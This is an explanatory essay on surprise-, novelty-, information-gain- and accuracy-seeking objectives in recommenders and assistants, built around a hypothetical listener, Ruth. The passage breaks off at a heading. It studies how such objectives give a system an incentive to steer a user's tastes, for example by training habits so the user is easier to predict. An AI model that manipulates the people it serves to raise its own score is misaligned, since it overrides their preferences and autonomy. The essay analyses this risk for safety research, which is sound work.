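# Surprise-Seeking and Predictability-Seeking Objectives and Their Pressure on Human Preferences

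## How a learning objective can push on the person it learns about

Surprise-seeking and predictability-seeking objectives are training targets for systems that learn about people. A surprise-seeking objective rewards a system when a person does something the system did not expect, or something that changes its beliefs about her. A predictability-seeking objective rewards a system for correctly forecasting what she will do. Developers can build either kind into a recommender system, a chatbot or a tutoring program, perhaps only to find out what somebody likes. But such a system also selects what the person sees, and her tastes may shift in response. The objective determines which shifts would raise the system's score and which would lower it.

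### One recording a day

An assistant offers Ruth one recording each morning, either jazz or folk. She plays it or skips it. The assistant notes her choice, updates its estimate of what she likes, and selects the next morning's recording.

The assistant's *policy* is the rule that determines the next recording from everything the assistant has recorded so far. Training raises a number called a *reward* or lowers one called a *loss*. The two differ only in sign, so a reward of one point for every correct forecast favours the same policy as a loss of one point for every wrong one. "Score" means either, signed so that higher is better. The assistant's *belief* is a set of probabilities, such as 0.9 that Ruth likes jazz and 0.1 that she does not.

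The assistant can observe Ruth's *choice*, which is what she does on a given morning, but not her *preference*. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. Economists often infer a person's preference from her choice and call it a "revealed preference", and recommender systems do much the same with clicks and plays. This inference needs extra assumptions. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, we cannot determine from observation both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it. Ruth may skip a jazz recording because she dislikes jazz, or because she likes it and is late for a train.

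### Entropy and divergence

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. It is the sum of each probability times minus its base-2 logarithm, and its unit is the bit. If the assistant predicts a 50% chance that Ruth will play this morning's recording, the entropy of its forecast is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If it predicts a 90% chance, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it is certain, the entropy is zero.

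*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or *divergence* for short, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it measures how far the assistant's belief after an observation is from its belief before. It is calculated by multiplying each possibility's new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then adding the results. If an assistant starts at even odds on whether Ruth likes jazz and reaches nine to one after observing her choices for a week, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

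The two measures can differ. Suppose the assistant's belief swings from nine to one in favour of jazz to nine to one against. The belief's entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, because the assistant is equally sure both times, but the divergence is about 2.5 bits.

### Three conditions for pressure

Here, an objective puts *pressure* on a person if the system could change them in a way that would improve its score, whether or not it ever does. The score is the one that training or planning uses to select among policies. Pressure requires all three of these conditions: the assistant's actions must affect Ruth (influence), Ruth's state must affect the score (dependence), and training or planning must credit the assistant's earlier actions with that later effect (credit).

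In a hypothetical example, the assistant offers Ruth either folk or jazz each morning and earns a point if it correctly forecasts whether she will play it. She plays folk 70% of the time it is offered, so the assistant can forecast "play" every time and average 0.7 points a morning. She plays jazz only half the time, so jazz averages 0.5 points. But after ten straight mornings of jazz offers, she forms a habit and plays it 90% of the time. Over thirty days, offering folk earns 21 points on average, while offering jazz earns 23, with 5 from the first ten mornings and 18 from the next twenty. The assistant can therefore earn two more points by changing Ruth's habits so that she is easier to predict.

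| Situation | Folk every morning | Jazz every morning |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 21 points | 23 points |
| No influence: jazz leaves Ruth as she was | 21 points | 15 points |
| No dependence: scoring uses Ruth's tastes on day one | 21 points | 15 points |
| No credit: training counts only the same morning's point | 0.7 for the morning | 0.5 for the morning |

Measuring influence requires a baseline, since Ruth might have come to like jazz on her own. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare how a person's preferences change under the system with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing, and count any difference as influence. "Doing nothing" is clear in a formula, but it is hard to define for a real service. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues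 (2023) ask whether it would mean random recommendations, a chronological list, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

Learners also differ in how much they can influence people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's power over its users as the largest average change in their data that any of its available actions could cause. The paper proves that if small changes in the data cause only small changes in the loss, this power limits how much the firm can gain by steering people rather than merely learning about them. Under that condition, an assistant that can barely influence Ruth has little to gain from steering her.

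The case for dependence is easiest to see in a feed that is rewarded for clicks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses a diagram of causes and effects to show that such a feed has an incentive to control a user's opinions because posts affect her opinions and her opinions affect her clicks. (*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes these two links as an ability and a motive.) Designers can do little about the first link, so the 2020 paper proposes cutting the second by rewarding the feed for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. Ruth's assistant would then earn points for predicting Ruth as she was on the first day, and a habit she formed later would not add to its score. The model has to stay free of the assistant's own effects, because updating it with Ruth's recent choices would let the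 habit affect the score again.

Credit is easy to overlook because it is part of the training procedure, not the objective. When each recording is scored only by the same morning's point, 0.5 loses to 0.7 and the assistant shows folk, although the 23 points are still available. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines useful terms for this. The "shift" is a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick the behaviour up, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Pressure, in the sense used here, corresponds to a revealed incentive, whether or not it is pursued. A developer can therefore create pressure by changing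 the training method without changing the objective.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put the difference into one identity. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a candidate to replace it, and D(φ) and D(θ) the data that people generate under each. Risk is the average loss of a model on some body of data. Then the loss of θ once it is in use is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))).

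The term before the plus sign is the loss on people as they are now, and reducing it is ordinary *learning*. The difference in the outer brackets is the change in the candidate's loss that results from people changing under it, and reducing that is *steering*. For example, suppose the loss is the daily rate of wrong forecasts for Ruth, and the present assistant shows her folk. The jazz policy has a loss of 0.5 on Ruth as she is now, but a steering term of −0.4 brings it down to 0.1 once the habit has formed. The folk policy has a loss of 0.3 and a steering term of zero. Training on past data selects folk because it compares only the first terms, 0.5 and 0.3, while a procedure that counts the whole sum compares 0.1 with 0.3 and selects jazz.

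Such a procedure doesn't require a machine that plans ahead. A company may run two versions of the assistant on separate groups of users for three months and keep the version with the higher score. That score includes the effects of whatever the version did to its users, so Hardt and colleagues list such trials among the methods that take a system's own effects into account. Weekly retraining on fresh data, by contrast, adapts to changes that the last version caused, without comparing how different versions would change Ruth.

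People can also change when the planning horizon is short. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender that looks only one step ahead and shows clickbait because it brings a higher immediate reward. Its users grow disillusioned with the recommendations, and a recommender with a longer horizon would have taken the resulting lower future reward into account. Carroll and colleagues class this as an incentive for influence because their definition requires only that every optimal policy change the person. Pressure is narrower because it requires the change itself to improve the score, which the users' disillusionment does not do. Removing one of the three conditions therefore removes the pressure, but people may still change considerably.

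### Behaviour, preference, pressure and intent

If the assistant stops offering folk, Ruth will play more jazz next week, even though her taste may not have changed. A preference can also change before behaviour does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a critique of a draft that covered only distortions of behaviour, warns that a system could alter a preference now and that the harmful behaviour might follow much later. For example, Ruth could go off folk in March but not give up her folk festival until August.

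Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preferences also influence each other. This makes a log of choices hard to interpret. As *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains, repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. For example, a log of thirty jazz plays does not show whether the user already liked jazz or came to like it through the assistant's influence.

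In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A morning habit might change what Ruth feels like hearing without changing her idea of herself as a folk singer. Kanwal and Tran also treat asking about a preference as an intervention in it, because people often make up an answer on the spot from the wording and the options in front of them. So an assistant that only asks questions can still satisfy the influence condition.

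An assistant under pressure to change Ruth's tastes may still fail to change them, because it has too little data to find the jazz strategy or because training settles on a worse policy. Her tastes can also change without any pressure from the assistant, for example if a friend lends her some records. An assistant with no incentive to change her tastes doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues consider having neither incentive often preferable, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. An assistant rewarded for keeping Ruth's tastes fixed would have a reason to withhold such arguments and evidence from her.

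Intent differs from incentive. An incentive concerns what the best policies would gain, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about machine minds and does not relieve designers of responsibility. While trying out recordings at random, the assistant might happen to show Ruth jazz ten mornings in a row and give her the habit. There would be both pressure and change, but the assistant would not have intended the change, and the company need not have intended it either.

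### The claim

In a 2019 discussion quoted by Carey and colleagues, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, alters users so that their behaviour is easier to predict, which helps the system choose items they will click on. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes an example based on the same worry, in which the designers want posts that suit each user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

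The reasoning seems to reverse if the assistant is instead rewarded more when its forecast gave Ruth's actual choice a lower probability. If its probabilities are accurate, its average reward equals the entropy of the forecast, which on a jazz morning is 1 bit while Ruth is undecided and 0.47 bits once she has the habit. Ruth and the recordings are the same as before, but the assistant now does better to insert a folk recording before the tenth jazz morning to keep the habit from forming, because the habit would lower its reward.

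The general claim is that rewarding accurate prediction would push people to be settled and easy to forecast, while rewarding surprise or information would push them to stay unsettled or keep doing something new. This effect may be less automatic than the example suggests. Over fifteen days instead of thirty, folk outscores jazz by 10.5 points to 9.5 even under the accuracy objective, because the assistant can score more from recordings that are already easy to forecast than from changing Ruth.

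## What surprise, novelty, information-gain and accuracy objectives reward

Most of these objectives come from research on exploration in reinforcement learning. When success at a task is rare, a program that learns only from success may never succeed, so researchers add an *intrinsic reward* calculated from the program's own experience. The choice of intrinsic reward is largely separate from the way the program learns. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows this for active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as one process. Researchers can replace the theory's usual objective with others and keep much of the rest the same. Ruth's assistant could keep one method of learning about her and use any of the rewards below. Researchers developed most of these rewards on games and simulated robots, so applying them to Ruth is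 an extrapolation.

### Surprise and prediction error

The surprisal reward is −log P(y), where y is what Ruth did and P(y) is the probability the assistant had given it. If the assistant forecast a 90% chance that she would play a recording, its reward is 0.15 bits if she plays the recording and 3.32 bits if she skips it.

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward on simulated robots and Atari games. Their program alternates between fitting a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and training a policy on the task reward plus a multiple of the surprisal. They had wanted to reward the divergence of the true probabilities from the model's, which measures how wrong the model is. But nobody running the program knows the true probabilities, so they used surprisal as an approximation. Its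 average contains an extra term:

average surprisal = divergence of the truth from the model + entropy of the truth.

Suppose Ruth plays folk on 70% of mornings, with no pattern to it, and the assistant forecasts 50%. The average surprisal is 1 bit, of which 0.12 comes from the bad forecast and 0.88 from Ruth's own irregularity. Correcting the forecast removes only the 0.12. The other 0.88 remains, which is why surprise rewards can draw a learner towards noise. Achiam and Sastry argue that this may not matter if the agent finds the task's rewards before its model is fully trained. That defence is weaker for an assistant that serves the same person for years.

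Other programs reward the size of the prediction error. In the curiosity module of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, the reward is

(η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where the features are a compressed description of the next state and η sets the scale. One network predicts those features from the current ones and the action. Another works backwards, guessing from the features before and after which action the agent took, and this second task determines what the features contain. Leaves moving in the wind don't help the network guess the action, so it has no reason to represent them.

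In Ruth's case, this filter might discard the mood she wakes up in. It would tend to keep her response to a recording, because that response helps identify which recording the assistant played. The module would then reward errors in predicting the part of Ruth that the assistant can influence, and therefore could pressure.

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that rewards prediction errors that differ from earlier ones. A memory network tries to reconstruct each new error from past errors, and the reward is larger when the reconstruction is worse. If Ruth skips recordings at random, the assistant's mistakes should soon become familiar and bring little reward, even though she is as hard to predict as before.

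### Novelty

A novelty reward depends on how often something has happened, whether or not the system expected it. The standard form is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the system has visited that state or taken that action. The reward falls quickly at first, from 1 at N = 1 to 0.5 at N = 4, then more slowly, to 0.1 at N = 100.

Raw counts fail when no two states are exactly alike, as with frames of a video game. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace them with a *pseudo-count*. A model estimates how probable a state is, first before and then after training on one more occurrence of it. If those probabilities are ρ and ρ′, the pseudo-count is

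ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

A large jump in an observation's probability after the model trains on it implies that the model's earlier data contained little like it. For example, if Ruth played a sea shanty on one morning out of ten, a simple frequency model gives a shanty a probability of ρ = 1/10 before she plays another and ρ′ = 2/11 after, and the pseudo-count formula returns a count of 1. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

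Novelty can be high when surprise is low, and the reverse. Suppose Ruth keeps her own playlist and each day adds a song from the next country in alphabetical order. Once the assistant has learned the pattern, its surprisal is zero, but each day's country is new and earns the full novelty reward. Suppose instead that she tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to play or skip the same recording. The surprisal stays at 1 bit, but after a hundred mornings, with about fifty plays and fifty skips, the novelty reward has fallen to 0.14.

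### Information gain and learning progress

An information-gain reward equals the divergence of the assistant's new belief about Ruth's preference from its old one. A single change of belief can earn this reward without making the assistant any more certain, as when its odds swing from nine to one for jazz to nine to one against. But the expected reward over all the answers the assistant thinks possible equals the expected fall in the entropy of its belief.

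The VIME algorithm (Houthooft, Chen et al., 2016) approximates this quantity with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights each have a probability distribution with a mean and a spread instead of a single value. After each observation, the program calculates how the new data would shift those distributions, measures the divergence between the shifted and the old ones, and adds a multiple of it to the task reward.

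Information gain takes more computation than surprisal. VIME, which rewards information gain, needs a separate backward pass through its network for every observation, whereas surprisal needs only forward passes. In a speed test by Achiam and Sastry, fifteen rounds of training took 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME and 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal. A developer who wants information gain therefore has a practical reason to settle for surprise, which also rewards irregularity in the person's behavior.

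Learning progress is another substitute. It compares an older and a newer model on the same observation:

log P_new(y) − log P_old(y).

If the newer model gave Ruth's choice a probability of 0.8 and the older one 0.6, the assistant earns 0.42 bits. If she is tossing a coin, a trained model gives 0.5 both times and the assistant earns nothing. The difficulty is choosing the older model. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) use a slowly updated average of past versions, which requires storing only one extra model. They call this reward γ-Progress and tested it on an agent that watched scripted balls in a virtual room. Some balls were still or moved at random, while others chased each other or played peekaboo. In the room with a mixture of these, γ-Progress produced better final predictions than every rival reward for six of the eight lifelike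 behaviours. The peekaboo ball responds when the agent looks at it, but its script never changes, so the agent can influence behaviour in this experiment but cannot change preferences.

A theorem by Bellemare and colleagues connects information gain to novelty. For a broad class of models of how often states occur, the information gain from seeing a state is at most one divided by its pseudo-count. The system can therefore learn little about how common a state is if it has already met that state many times. The theorem sets no lower bound, so the system may get a high novelty reward for a rare state and learn nothing from it. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, found no work that maximised this form of information gain directly; researchers used counts and pseudo-counts instead.

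### Accuracy

The usual accuracy objective is the log-likelihood, log P(y), which is surprisal with the sign reversed. Unlike the earlier score of one point per correct forecast, it also depends on confidence. When Ruth plays a recording, the assistant scores −0.74 bits if it gave that a 60% probability and −0.15 bits if it gave it 90%.

Achiam and Sastry's program fits its model by standard maximum likelihood, which lowers the average surprisal of the recorded data, but updates its policy to raise the surprisal of what comes next. The log-likelihood can put pressure on Ruth only when it also helps determine what she hears.

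Kim and colleagues show that rewarding accuracy and rewarding learning progress are essentially equivalent if the test stays the same. Suppose the model's loss on a fixed set of test questions falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.5. The two reductions, 0.2 and 0.3, add up to the starting loss minus the final loss. Every policy starts with the same loss, so rewarding the reductions favours the same behaviour as penalising the final loss. This assumes that the right answers don't change. If a user's preferences change during training, an assistant can make progress on the new preferences without ending up with a lower loss.

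### Splitting the uncertainty

A short identity connects surprise, information gain and accuracy. Let w be Ruth's preference, y her next choice and p the assistant's probabilities. For any w and y,

−log p(y) = log [p(y|w)/p(y)] − log p(y|w),

because the two p(y|w) terms cancel. Bayes' rule makes the ratio p(y|w)/p(y) equal to p(w|y)/p(w), the assistant's belief in w after the choice divided by its belief before. Averaging over every preference and choice, weighted by the assistant's own probabilities, then gives

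uncertainty about the next choice = expected information gain + randomness that would remain if the preference were known.

The expected gain is the *epistemic* uncertainty, which more observations could remove. The remaining randomness is *aleatoric*. Ruth's late train is an example, unless the assistant has access to the timetable.

On average, a surprise reward increases with the whole sum, so it rises if the assistant knows less about Ruth's preference or if Ruth becomes more erratic. An accuracy objective penalises the whole sum, so the assistant can improve its score by learning about her or by making her less erratic. Information gain is the sum minus the remaining randomness, so it is highest for a person who is sure of her answers but whom the assistant can't yet predict. These averages assume that the assistant's probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, as with the 50% forecast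 for folk, the actual average surprisal will differ from the assistant's estimate.

### Three questions for Ruth

Suppose the assistant thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer jazz or folk, and can ask her one yes/no question. It might ask whether she prefers jazz, whether the first of two identical copies of a recording sounds better, or whether she wants to go to a jazz club on Friday.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if she prefers jazz | Chance of "yes" if she prefers folk | Total uncertainty | Remaining randomness | Expected gain |
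|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers jazz? | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| First copy better? | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Jazz club on Friday? | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The assistant expects "yes" half the time in every row, so the total is always 1 bit. A surprise reward and an accuracy objective therefore score every question the same, and only information gain ranks them.

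Repeating the questions also separates the other two objectives. After one answer, the jazz question has no uncertainty left. The club question still has 0.68 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.21 is expected information gain, if Ruth answers afresh each time. With further repeats, its uncertainty settles near 0.47 bits and the gain near zero. The question about the copies stays at 1 bit however often it is asked. An assistant rewarded for surprise would do best to keep asking about the copies, while one rewarded for accuracy would do best to keep asking whether she prefers jazz, because it already knows the answer.

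In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn what a user wants by showing her possible movements and asking which she prefers. A popular method, volume removal, selects questions by how many wrong hypotheses about her preferences the answer should eliminate. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer reveals nothing. In practice, the method's search often stops at some other question, but it still produces choices that are nearly impossible to make, such as whether the robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

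Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer to a question minus the person's own uncertainty. Simulated robots that selected questions this way learned faster, and users found the questions easier, including in trials with a physical robot. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a follow-up to this work, attributes confusing questions to selecting only by the robot's uncertainty. This is good evidence that subtracting the person's uncertainty matters when a robot is observing a person, although these experiments treat the person's preference as fixed.

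### Six rewards in simulated mazes

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards on the same learner. Three were novelty, surprise and information gain. The other three were *empowerment*, which rewards having many options with predictable results; the *maximum occupancy principle*, which rewards both surprise and varied actions; and *successor-predecessor exploration*, which favours places that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

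The agents explored 100-state mazes, starting with no knowledge of the layout. Of the five classes of maze, one was plain, one had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into, one had a "source" room with exits to many places, one had a room where actions had random results, and one combined these features. The researchers ran each reward for 2,000 steps in 50 mazes of each class and measured how many states the agent had missed, how accurate its model of the maze was, and how evenly it had spread its visits. They then repeated the comparison on 135 variant classes.

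The ranking depended on both the maze and the goal. Across the variants, information gain was best on average at finding states and building an accurate model, while novelty was best at spreading visits evenly. But in the mazes with a sink, novelty was also best at finding states, because agents seeking surprise or information tried every untested action and kept falling in. In a further test that changed one feature of the maze, novelty was among the best rewards for finding states when most of the maze was a straight line, and among the worst when it branched heavily. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on every goal in every class.

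These results count against treating "curiosity" as a single objective with a single effect, but they are weaker evidence about people. The mazes kept the same rules however often an agent visited them, so the study shows where each reward leads an agent but not how the agent would alter what it visits. The researchers also tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each combination of reward, goal and maze class, and gave every agent a perfect memory, which few deployed systems have.

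Gruaz and colleagues also found that two rewards can be closely correlated and still lead to different behaviour. They calculated all six rewards for an agent moving at random, and while the agent was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. Both were high for unfamiliar actions and low for familiar, predictable ones. But with enough experience, agents trained to seek surprise spent much of their time in the random room, while those trained to seek information gain drifted towards acting at random because there was nothing left to learn. A company that compared the two rewards only during an assistant's first weeks with Ruth could easily conclude that they were interchangeable.

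## Telling what is unknown about a person from what is random in their choices

An assistant rewarded for information gain must estimate how much of its uncertainty about Ruth is epistemic, which more observations could remove, and how much is aleatoric, which they could not. Her choices don't directly show the split. A 50% forecast is equally compatible with a firm taste that the assistant hasn't discovered and with no taste at all.

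### Five reasons for a 50% forecast

Suppose the assistant gives each of these recordings a 50% chance of being played:

| Recording | Why the forecast is 50% | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Choral mass | Ruth always plays or always skips choral music, but the assistant has never offered her any | Offering it once |
| Slow piano piece | She plays it when she wakes up in a quiet mood, as she does on half of all mornings | Asking about her mood that morning |
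| Second take of a guitar tune | She doesn't care whether she hears it | Nothing |
| Brass band march | She usually plays it when she drives to work and skips it when she walks | Knowing how she is travelling |
| Opera aria | She shares the account with her brother, and one of them always plays it while the other always skips it | Knowing who is listening |

The choral mass is a case of pure ignorance, which one answer resolves, and the guitar tune is a case of pure randomness. The other three are harder to classify because whether they reflect ignorance or randomness depends on what the assistant can observe. In the brass band case, another hundred mornings of observation won't help an assistant that has no record of how Ruth travels, because it needs a different kind of data.

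We can split the apparent randomness further. For a fixed preference,

randomness in the choice = information the unseen context would supply + randomness that would remain if the context were known.

If Ruth drives on half of all mornings, and plays the march 90% of the time when she drives and 10% when she walks, then whether she plays it on a given morning has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing how she is travelling would reduce that by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. An assistant without that knowledge counts the whole bit as aleatoric, or random in her choice.

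The opera aria has the same structure, with the listener's identity as the missing context. Neither Ruth nor her brother is unsure about opera. Their choices look random only because the assistant pools them, as a company does when it fits one model to thousands of users. A mood differs from both because it passes. Knowing Ruth's mood today may say nothing about tomorrow's, so the assistant would have to ask again. (A preference that really changes also makes old answers out of date.)

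The assistant can learn that a person is indifferent. Suppose it thinks Ruth is equally likely to always play the guitar tune, never play it, or decide by tossing a coin. Its forecast is 50%, with 1 bit of total uncertainty, of which 0.67 is epistemic. If she plays the tune on Monday, the total falls to 0.65 bits. If she then skips it on Tuesday, only the coin toss fits both days, and the total rises back to 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. The forecast is as uncertain as it was at the start, but the assistant now knows everything there is to know about Ruth and the guitar tune.

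### Agents that seek only knowledge

The clearest theory of this distinction concerns idealised agents with no task except to learn about their surroundings. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), proposed an agent that needs no reward from a teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It starts with a list of possible environments and gives each a weight according to how likely it is to be the real one. Its forecast for an observation e is

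P(e) = the sum, over all the environments, of weight × probability of e in that environment.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), use this formula to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The weights represent the agent's ignorance about which environment it is in, while the probabilities represent noise, since an environment may behave randomly even when the agent knows which one it is.

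Aslanides and colleagues compare three rewards. The "Shannon" agent receives the surprisal, −log P(e). The "Square" agent receives −P(e), so it also gets more reward for improbable observations. The "Kullback–Leibler" agent receives the decrease in the entropy of its weights, which on average equals the information gain. Shannon and Square are *entropy seekers*, while Kullback–Leibler is an *information seeker*.

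If environments are deterministic, all three are reasonable explorers. Each possible environment then gives every observation a probability of zero or one, so a forecast in between can come only from uncertainty about which environment is real. Once environments can be random, P(e) may be low because of the weights on the environments, the probabilities they assign to e, or both, and an entropy seeker gets the same reward in each case.

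An entropy-seeking objective can easily score a question with a random answer above a useful one. Suppose the assistant can ask Ruth to name any song, and she is equally likely to name any of a hundred. Each answer has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, however often the assistant asks. The answer to a yes/no question about her tastes has an average surprisal of at most 1 bit if the forecast is accurate. An entropy seeker would therefore keep asking for songs, while an information seeker that already knew how she picked them would learn nothing by asking.

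*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which the only randomness is whether any observation arrives. In a version with Ruth, the assistant can text her "Do you prefer jazz?", which she answers one time in ten, or "Did you get this message?", which she answers half the time and always with "yes". Suppose the assistant's entropy formula counts only replies and leaves out silence. If the assistant has no idea whether Ruth prefers jazz, "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.05, and the jazz question scores 0.43 bits. The other question scores 0.5 bits, so the assistant asks that one and learns nothing about her tastes. Rescaling the probabilities of the replies to add up to one corrects this, because the jazz question then scores 1 bit and the other scores zero.

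The information seeker has stronger guarantees. Leike and Hutter report that both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible by their own measures in any computable world without chance, but the information seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that in random worlds the information seeker also learns such predictions, does not count noise as information, and avoids actions that would trap it permanently.

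These theorems are a good reason in principle to prefer information gain to surprise, but they depend on two conditions that a real assistant won't meet. First, the agent's list of possible environments must include the real one, but an assistant's model of Ruth will leave out most of her life. Second, the agent must be able to calculate its best policy. Leike and Hutter show that a program can get ever closer to a nearly optimal policy, but nobody running it can tell how close it is.

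### Hooked on noise

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small versions of these agents and tested them in mazes on a ten-by-ten grid. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", he placed a tile that gave out random signals next to the starting position. It had so many possible signals that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find elsewhere. Both entropy seekers stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information seeker ignored it and explored the maze as usual.

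Aslanides designed that maze as a trap, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does. He also ran the agents in a maze without the noisy tile, where the main source of chance was a dispenser that paid out on 75% of the steps an agent spent there. He gave them either a broad model, in which every tile was a separate open question, or a narrow one, in which the agent already knew the layout and had only to find the dispenser. These are the average shares of the reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs:

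| Agent | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeker | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Square entropy seeker | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Shannon entropy seeker | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The information seeker's lead is clear with the broad model. It is less convincing with the narrow one, because results varied widely between runs (the standard deviations were 20 to 30 percentage points). Once the information seeker had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn within its model and wandered at random. The entropy seekers stayed at the dispenser, which was now the only thing they could not predict.

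The choice of model therefore matters a lot, even with the right objective. If the assistant's model of Ruth covers only whether she prefers jazz or folk, an information-gain reward will fall to almost nothing within weeks, however much else there is to learn about her.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning call this trap the *noisy TV problem*. If an agent is rewarded for prediction errors and finds a television showing static, it can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning rewards and stays in front of the screen. The random room in Gruaz and colleagues' mazes had a similar effect on agents that sought surprise.

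One defence is to ignore whatever the agent's actions don't affect, as the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues does with leaves in the wind. This helps less if the agent holds a television's remote control, since each button press brings up an unpredictable channel and the picture therefore depends on the agent's action. An assistant that asks Ruth questions is in much the same position, because her erratic answers are responses to what it asks.

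### Estimating the split in practice

A developer can't list every possible Ruth, so practical systems usually compare a handful of models. In an *ensemble*, the developer trains several models on the same task with different random starting points, and often on different samples of the data. If the models agree that a choice is a toss-up, the system treats it as random. If each is confident but they contradict one another, the system treats the choice as unknown. In symbols,

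epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the separate forecasts.

For example, suppose four models all give a 50% chance that Ruth will play the guitar tune. The average forecast has 1 bit of entropy, as does each separate forecast, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. For the choral mass, two models give 95% and two give 5%. The average forecast is again 50%, with 1 bit of entropy, but the separate forecasts have only 0.29 bits each. The difference, 0.71 bits, is the estimate of how much the assistant could learn by offering the mass.

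*BALD* (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) is the rule of asking the question for which this difference is largest. It is the information-gain rule with a set of models in place of exact beliefs. With only one model, the difference is zero for every question, so the system treats all its uncertainty as noise.

The estimate is only as good as the variety among the models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on *reward models*, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of texts to score text. They used choices between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random, let a selection rule pick one, and showed the model which summary the person had preferred, until it had seen 4,096 answers. One rule picked the comparison with the highest total uncertainty, another picked the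 one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and a third chose a member of the ensemble at random and picked the comparison it scored highest. None did significantly better than picking at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and treated its forecasts as the truth, so that they knew how random each answer was. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three models in the ensemble and reached at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's overall forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that when it was 70% confident it was right about 70% of the time. A developer could therefore find an assistant's forecasts reliable and still have a poor estimate of how much of the uncertainty came from ignorance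 rather than randomness.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike, because all had started from the same pre-trained language model. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used ensembles in simulated robotics and Atari games, and found that selecting questions by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving's 2022 result covers one task and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it is best read as an early warning rather than a finding about current reward models.

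### When BALD collapsed

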